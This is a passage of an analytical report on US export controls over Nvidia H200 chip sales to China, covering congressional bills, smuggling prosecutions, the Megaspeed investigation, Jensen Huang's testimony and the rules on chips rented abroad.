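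Even with perfect monitoring, H200 sales could indirectly help the Chinese military. A company that trains its models on H200s needs fewer Huawei chips, and the military could use the ones it doesn't buy. The Chinese government could arrange this, as it was already rationing factory capacity to prioritize Huawei's orders, according to a report Moolenaar cited. Limiting the total number of H200s reduces this benefit without requiring BIS to know who uses each chip, so it is a more dependable safeguard than checking individual buyers.

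## Attempts in Congress to block or restrict the sales

Members of both parties tried to pass laws limiting chip sales to China before and after Trump approved the H200. None of their bills had become law by December 4, 2026, although congressional leaders had agreed to put two of the four main ones into the annual defense bill. Only the SAFE Chips Act would have banned H200 sales outright.

| Bill | Mechanism | Effect on an H200 license | Progress by December 4, 2026 |
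| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAIN AI Act | American buyers come first | Possible only if American orders did not have to wait | Passed the Senate in the 2026 defense bill, then dropped |
| SAFE Chips Act | Fixed refusal | Automatic refusal | Referred to the Senate Banking Committee |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Review by Congress | A 30-day wait, during which Congress could block the license | Agreed for the 2027 defense bill |
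| Chip Security Act | Location checks | Tracking or monitoring of the chips after export | Agreed for the 2027 defense bill |

### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would have required chipmakers to fill outstanding American orders before exporting advanced chips to China, and stopped them from offering better prices abroad, according to Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*. Nvidia could probably have met these terms, like the supply conditions in the January rule, more easily for H200s in stock than for new ones.

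Supporters attached the GAIN AI Act to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so members often attach bills to it that might not pass alone. The Senate approved the fiscal year 2026 version, including the GAIN AI Act, by 77 to 20 in October 2025. Senators were voting on the whole defense bill, so the margin is weak evidence of support for the chip measure.

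Negotiators dropped the measure from the final bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026). This was in December 2025, the month Trump approved the H200 sales.

*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) says that the January export rule incorporated the act's "core principles." That phrase fairly describes the certifications about American supply, but BIS can rewrite a rule without asking Congress, which it could not do with a law.

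### The SAFE Chips Act

Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons introduced the SAFE Chips Act on December 4, 2025, with two more senators from each party. *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2025) described the bill as writing Trump's own limits into law. Four days later, Trump lifted those limits for the H200, so the bill now contradicted the policy its Republican sponsors had said it supported. Coons and Jeanne Shaheen, another of the sponsors, questioned Lutnick about chip sales the following April.

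The act would require a license for advanced data center chips going to China and order the Commerce Department to deny every application. It covers any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, a limit the H200 far exceeds. Its limit on memory bandwidth is 4,100 gigabytes per second, just above the H20's 4,000, so Nvidia could have kept selling the H20, a weaker chip.

Ricketts's office said the refusal would last at least 30 months, but U.S. Congress' *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025) sets no end date for it. Commerce could not change the technical limits for the first 30 months. After that, it would first need to win a majority vote of an interagency committee and brief Congress. If the bill had become law when the senators introduced it, the limits would have stayed fixed until June 2028.

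The Senate referred the bill to its Banking Committee, and no vote appears to have followed. Gregory Meeks proposed a similar ban in the House that December, but the Foreign Affairs Committee had not taken it up by late January, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on December 18, 2025, ten days after Trump's announcement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which he chairs, approved it 42 to 2 on January 21, with one member voting present. By mid-May the bill had 34 cosponsors, 30 of them Republicans, according to PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act*.

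The bill divides chips into two groups. Commerce would have to refuse licenses for "restricted" chips, which include any with a TPP of 21,000 or more, such as Blackwells. Less powerful chips are also restricted if they were first marketed after January 1, 2026, and exceed lower limits, including a TPP of 4,800. This would stop Nvidia from designing another chip to fit just under the main limit. The H200 is older and slower, so it is a "covered" chip, which Commerce could still license.

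Mast offered the bill as an amendment to the House defense bill in June 2026. Under that version, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), an H200 sale would face these steps:

1. All existing licenses for covered chips would end on the day the bill became law. That would include the licenses BIS had already granted for H200s.
2. Commerce would have to deny new applications within one business day until 14 days after it gave Congress a national AI strategy. The amendment sets no deadline for the strategy, so the administration would largely decide how long the freeze lasted.
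3. BIS would then send two congressional committees the application, the proposed license and several certifications at least 30 days before approving a sale, or 60 days in the summer.
4. Congress could block the license by passing a joint resolution during that time.

The certifications might restrict sales more than the threat of a resolution. BIS would have to certify that the government had no information that the buyer supported China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. It would probably struggle to say this about Alibaba or Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. BIS would also have to certify that the sale would not reduce the American lead in installed computing power. But BIS would write these certifications itself, under an administration that wanted the sales.

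### How well the arms-sales model works

Mast took the review process from the law on arms exports, which since 1976 has required the government to notify Congress of major sales. Khawam found that members have introduced about 300 resolutions to block arms sales under that law and that none has succeeded. A joint resolution needs the president's signature or, after a veto, a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Trump had announced the H200 sales himself and would presumably have vetoed a resolution against them.

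Khawam argues that Congress has more influence over arms sales before the formal notice. The State Department usually tells the committees about a sale informally 20 to 40 days earlier, and it generally waits if a senior member objects. This is only a custom, and in February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion of arms sales to Israel despite such an objection. The AI OVERWATCH Act does not create an informal stage for chips, and an administration that opposed the review would have little reason to offer one.

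The review could still make a license harder to approve, because Congress would learn the buyer and the number of chips before the sale, when it could still object. With the H200, the public did not see detailed figures until months after BIS had approved the licenses.

### The objections and the sponsors' replies

David Sacks replied "Correct" to a post on X saying that the AI OVERWATCH Act "handicaps Trump's ability" to position the United States against China. The post also accused opponents of Trump and former Democratic officials of orchestrating the bill. Mast answered that he was supporting Trump's existing ban on the most advanced chips. He openly disagreed with Sacks about the H200, saying Sacks was free to recommend the sales to Trump but "I advise the opposite." Mast also said he had based the committee's version partly on technical help from the administration.

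Republican Darrell Issa of California, who voted present, objected that the bill would turn Congress into a regulator. He suggested moving the review to the start of the application process so it would not delay production. Members could then have objected while officials were still examining the buyer, but they would have known less about the final terms.

Critics also argued that the bill interfered with the president's power over foreign affairs. Khawam considers this objection weak, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and the president controls exports under laws that Congress passed. In the defense bill for fiscal year 1999, Congress moved control of commercial satellite exports from Commerce to the State Department because of concerns about China.

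Huang publicly opposed the bill. Shortly before the committee vote, around a dozen conservative influencers attacked it within two days in very similar words, and two of them made the same typo. Mast blamed Huang and his "paid minions." Khawam notes that several of the accounts had ties to a firm that had run undisclosed paid campaigns. But nobody has shown who paid for this one, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection.

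The bill's supporters also lobbied. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation gave Republicans on the committee a fact sheet answering the criticism, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). FDD Action, a hawkish campaign group, argued in *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) that American companies should not have to wait behind Chinese customers for chips.

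### The Chip Security Act

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsored the Chip Security Act in the House. It would require the Commerce Department to set standards for "chip security mechanisms," ways to check that an exported chip has gone where the seller said it would. The Foreign Affairs Committee announced in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* that it had approved the bill on March 26 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026).

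The act would add the location check that the January rule lacks, making it harder for a licensed buyer to resell the chips unnoticed. It would not forbid or delay an H200 license, and it would do little about rented computing power.

Location checks could also make Beijing less willing to allow imports of the chips, since China's internet regulator had cited proposals for such checks when it summoned Nvidia over the H20.

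### The bills approved on the day of Lutnick's testimony

On April 22, as Lutnick explained to senators why Nvidia had sold no H200s, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a package of export-control bills. Lokmat Times' *US House panel clears 20 measures to curb China’s chip ambitions* (2026) put the number at 20. The day before, FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) had urged members to support 15 bills.

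The most important bill was the MATCH Act, introduced by Republican Michael Baumgartner. It would restrict sales of essential chipmaking machines to China and press allies to do the same. The committee also approved rewards for people who report export violations to BIS, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*.

A bill from Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, would enforce a presumption of denial for sensitive technology, according to *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (Office of Rep. Michael McCaul, 2026). If the presumption covered the H200, the bill would reverse the change that BIS made in January.

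Bloomberg Law expected the White House and industry to object to the bills (*AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House*, 2026). Committee approval had no legal effect on the sales, since the bills still had to pass both chambers.

### The 2027 defense bill

Banks and Elizabeth Warren led the effort to put the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH acts into the next defense bill. In July they got all three into a package of amendments to the Senate version. The sponsors had shortened the AI OVERWATCH Act's ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months, according to a news report reposted as *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

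The defense bill then stalled for reasons unrelated to chips. On July 14 the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debate, short of the required 60 votes, because Democrats objected to the Iran war and the bill's cost. The House passed its own version eight days later by 216 to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

According to Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026), Nvidia and AMD used the delay to lobby the administration to remove or soften the chip measures. In November, lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that the measures had become more likely to pass after allegations that Huang had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026).

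Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for including the three acts in the defense bill for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the acts and expected to release the full bill within days.

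Scott backed the measures shortly before his committee questioned Huang. At that hearing, Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the GAIN AI Act, and asked how Huang could now say he supported it. Faisal reported that Huang said he did not recall the comment.

The agreed version would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. Commerce could still license H200s, so Warren's summary of the three measures, "Don't send chips to China," is too broad. The final wording will determine whether existing H200 licenses would end, as they would under Mast's June version.

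### Why Congress had not stopped the sales

Opponents had large majorities in committee, but they needed a law that Trump would sign or that two thirds of both chambers would support over his veto. The annual defense bill offered the best chance, and after negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act in December 2025, the next opportunity was a year away. Trump could also veto the 2027 bill. Congress overrode his veto of the 2021 defense bill, but the House's four-vote margin in July suggests another override would not be certain.

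Opponents of chip sales to China were less united on the H200 than on Blackwell. At the January committee meeting, Democrat Gabe Amo proposed adding a statement that selling H200s to China endangered national security. The committee rejected it along party lines, then approved the bill almost unanimously. Meeks said he wished the bill had banned the H200 directly. Making H200 sales subject to review instead of banning them helped keep Republican support, since Republicans could oppose the sales without voting to overrule Trump.

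There is little evidence that this opposition slowed licensing. Nvidia announced its first H200 license five weeks after the committee's 42 to 2 vote, and by May 11, less than three weeks after the April package, BIS had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips. Congress may have influenced the terms more than the timing, since the January rule borrowed from the GAIN AI Act. But the dispute that reportedly held up the first licenses was over customer checks, not American supply.

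The bills could also have affected Nvidia's and its customers' plans, because companies considering H200 orders had to allow for the risk that a new law might cancel the license before the chips arrived. That risk was a reason to hold back large orders, but also to ship licensed chips quickly. Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping in November, as the chip measures were gaining support, but gave no reason.

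## Nvidia chips that reached China without a license

Lutnick's April statement was about sales, and the Nvidia filing that supports it covers only the company's own shipments. Chinese companies could also use advanced Nvidia chips by buying ones smuggled into China or by renting them in data centers abroad. Renting was generally legal until November 2026.

### The smuggling case announced on December 8, 2025

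Hours before Trump approved H200 sales, the Justice Department disclosed an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. A Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped fund the scheme.

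At $27,000 per chip, the price Nvidia later planned to charge Chinese customers for the H200, that would be about 5,900 chips:

$160 million ÷ $27,000 ≈ 5,900

Fewer than that reached China, because the total includes failed attempts and chips that went to other destinations. The department did not say how many were H200s, but it said the smugglers' chips ended up in mainland China and Hong Kong, among other places. Some H200s had therefore almost certainly arrived long before Washington licensed any.

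Prosecutors also charged the owner of a technology company in New York and the head of a Beijing IT company's American subsidiary, but had yet to prove either man's guilt. According to the complaint against the first man, conspirators bought chips through intermediaries who pretended the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries where exports need no license. Workers in American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company. The second man allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabeled chips and, after the authorities detained a shipment, discussed what to tell them.

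The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Hsu was due to be sentenced on February 18, 2026, and faced up to ten years in prison.

The January export rule could not have stopped a smuggling scheme like this, because its certifications and laboratory tests apply only to exporters who request a license.

Gatekeeper was one of several such cases. In a joint statement with Commerce, the Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, accused of smuggling "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors." Nvidia's licensed H200 sales to China through October 2026 were less than $3.3 billion, so the illegal trade may have been about as large. The comparison is rough because the statement covers allegations as well as convictions and does not list the chips involved.

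### What investigators suspect about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, was long one of Nvidia's bigger customers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) reports that it acquired between $4.6 billion and $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2023 on, including more than 136,000 GPUs. That is more chips than Nvidia is likely to have sold to China under its H200 licenses. In an October 2025 letter, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, described Megaspeed as a spin-off of 7Road, a company owned by the Chinese government, according to swark.today's *Senator Cotton Requests Investigation into Megaspeed for Skirting U.S. Export Laws* (2025).

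US investigators suspect that Megaspeed sent some of its chips into China. Renting the chips to Chinese customers over the internet, without moving them, would generally have been legal under the rules of the time, so the case depends largely on whether the chips are still in the data centers where they are supposed to be.

The table lists the main events. The accounts from unnamed officials come from a New York Times investigation, as summarized in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

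| Date | Event | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation | Joint statement by Commerce and Justice |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | Joint statement and Nvidia |
| June 2025 | US agents and Singaporean officers inspect Megaspeed and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang | Joint statement |
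| August 2025 | Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, emails BIS officials about the case | Unnamed official |
| Later in 2025 | Justice takes the lead, and Commerce pauses its own work | Joint statement for the first part, unnamed sources for the second |
| November 23, 2026 | Commerce puts Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List | Federal Register filing |

The departments did not say what the inspectors found, and no charges against Megaspeed had become public by early December 2026. Megaspeed says its business is "legitimate and lawful." Singapore police found too little evidence to accuse Alice Huang of offenses over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role. They were still investigating the company and six other people, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation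 began in 2024* (2026).

The Entity List decision does not prove smuggling either, because Commerce can list a company on reasonable grounds for suspicion, a lower standard than the proof beyond a reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction.

It is also unclear whether the chips at issue included H200s. Megaspeed was buying large amounts of Nvidia hardware when the H200 was new, so it may well have bought some, but the joint statement names no chip models. The evidence that smugglers took H200s to China comes from the Texas case.

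Megaspeed imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after Nvidia stopped selling to it in 2025, according to Bloomberg findings reported in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia did not necessarily break its own ban, since server makers and distributors resell many of its chips and some of the hardware could have left Nvidia before June 2025. But the imports show that a "no sell" list had limited effect on a buyer with other suppliers.

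### Whether the government warned Nvidia

BIS can formally notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a license to ship to a particular customer. Nvidia says it never received such a letter about Megaspeed and that it blocked the company voluntarily. No public record contradicts Nvidia on this. Megaspeed was also not on the Entity List at the time. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Gregory Meeks asking why the administration "did not tell Nvidia about its national security concerns."

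Nvidia had informal warnings, including an obvious one in May 2025, when Commerce requested sales records. Nvidia blocked Megaspeed the next month. Jensen Huang has since said he learned of a government investigation into the company in 2024, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in its data centers.

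These details matter legally because a company can break US export rules without receiving a letter. The rules forbid a seller from going ahead when it knows a violation is about to occur, and they treat deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge. Huang says Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. To test his claim, investigators would need to know how many chips Nvidia sold to Megaspeed after learning of the investigation, and how many it sold after Megaspeed resisted scrutiny.

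### Huang's resignation and what he conceded

Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, after reports of extramarital affairs, one of them with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. Some US officials suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies that she is a spy, and Reuters could not verify the allegation. Colette Kress was running Nvidia as interim chief executive when she announced five days later that it had stopped licensed H200 shipments.

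The board unanimously reinstated Huang on November 23, the day Commerce listed Megaspeed. According to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026), the directors said they were confident, based on input from senior levels of the US government, that his return posed no national security risk.

On December 1, two House committees questioned Huang under oath behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. In 2025 he had said publicly that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." According to *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, he now acknowledged seeing reports of smuggling and did not deny that it had occurred, but would not say whether he stood by his earlier remark. Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, also said Huang had agreed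 under oath that some chips had gone to China.

Huang was more direct at a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee two days later. He told its chairman, Tim Scott, that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026) and maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules.

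Huang's admission was general and did not extend to Megaspeed. In his prepared statement for the House, he wrote that the company had not smuggled anything, "to the best of my knowledge." The admission added little to what was known about smuggling, since Hsu had pleaded guilty more than a year earlier, but it is more useful as evidence about Nvidia. Hsu's scheme ran until May 2025, and Huang said he had known about the Megaspeed investigation since 2024, so his denial in 2025 was at best poorly informed.

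Huang also told the House committees that he did not recall or know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company, or why it had stopped selling to it. The Republican chairmen counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in the transcript, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Huang repeatedly said that Teter was responsible for customer checks, and some gaps are understandable in a chief executive who delegates that work.

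The testimony weakens one of the safeguards on licensed H200 sales, Nvidia's certification that the chips are not for military use. Huang told the committees that he was not familiar with military uses of Nvidia's technology and would defer to the government on them. But the government depends on exporters for much of what it knows about the buyers.

### The criticism of Lutnick

Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List about 17 months after its agents inspected the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four departments had wanted the listing for months but that "commerce has the pen," according to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026). Commerce chairs the interagency committee that votes on additions to the list, and it publishes the decisions. Axios reported that Bessent confronted Lutnick about the delay at a White House meeting, but Commerce denies that he did. Pete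 Ricketts, the Nebraska Republican behind the SAFE Chips Act, said Commerce still had to explain the delay to Congress.

The delay may have helped Megaspeed import the $787 million worth of chips that Bloomberg traced. Commerce usually refuses licenses to supply listed companies, so listing Megaspeed in mid-2025 would have made those imports far harder.

Critics have also asked whether Lutnick's friendship with Huang affected his department's oversight. Cantor Fitzgerald, the investment bank he led before joining the government, held about $1.2 billion in Nvidia stock around the time of his nomination, according to CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips*. These ties justify examining his decisions but are not evidence that he delayed the listing to help Nvidia.

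Nvidia's lawyer, Teter, contacted BIS officials about the Megaspeed investigation, according to Public Trust Tracker's summary of a New York Times account. He told them that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them, but they declined to meet him. When they forwarded his emails, Kessler told them within hours to handle the case "strictly by the book." Commerce later paused the investigation, reportedly because the Justice Department asked it to. The headline of Stanciuc (2026), *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, could suggest instead that Teter got it stopped.

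Commerce says it has enforced its rules aggressively. In their joint statement, the two departments credited the investigation to "the excellent work of the Department of Commerce under Secretary Howard Lutnick." They did not explain why the listing took so long. Megaspeed had known of the government's interest since the June 2025 inspection, so it seems less likely that prosecutors wanted Commerce to wait to avoid alerting a suspect.

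Lutnick is due to testify under oath before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Testimony Broadens Scrutiny of Nvidia’s China-Related Chip Risks* (2026). The committee has authorized a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily. Scott has also ordered Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro Computer. He has asked for a list of every "is informed" letter that BIS has issued since January 2025, which should show whether Nvidia received one about Megaspeed.

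### Chips rented abroad

Export controls traditionally apply when someone ships a product or transfers it to a new owner. A Malaysian company could generally buy Nvidia chips for a data center in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese AI developer, which never took possession of them. The developer could even rent Blackwells, which Nvidia could not sell to China. In his opening statement on December 3, Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

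According to the estimate cited earlier, this route gave Chinese companies at least eight times as much computing power in 2026 as licensed H200 sales did.

BIS restricted the practice with a rule that took effect on November 19. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026), advanced AI chips now need a license if they are for use in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule is an interim final rule, which means it took effect before BIS finished considering public comments, so BIS may still change it.

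The rule lets the government control who uses a chip as well as where it is, but users are harder to check. BIS will have to rely heavily on what data center operators know about their customers, and a Chinese company could try to rent chips through a firm based outside China.

The rule took effect two days after Nvidia announced the end of its licensed shipments. Chinese companies were losing access to licensed and rented chips at about the same time, which probably made smuggling more profitable.

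### What this means for the April statement

These cases are consistent with Lutnick's statement that Nvidia had sold no H200s to Chinese companies under the new policy. Smugglers get chips into China without a licensed sale, and a company that rents computing power abroad has not bought a chip. Even if prosecutors proved the Megaspeed case, it would not change the number of H200s sold to Chinese companies, because Nvidia sold those chips to a company in Singapore.

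Smuggled and rented chips do not explain the lack of sales very well. Chinese companies still sought hundreds of thousands of H200s, and the price of H200 servers on the mainland had tripled by October, which would not have happened if the smuggled and rented chips had met China's needs. Rented chips may have made it easier for Beijing to restrict imports, since China's leading AI companies could keep training models abroad. But no Chinese official is known to have given that as a reason.

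When Chris Coons asked Lutnick to confirm that no H200s had gone to companies affiliated with China, Lutnick said that was his understanding. His answer was right about licensed exports, which they had been discussing, but almost certainly wrong if taken literally. The Justice Department had announced the Texas case four months earlier, and agents from Lutnick's department had helped investigate it.
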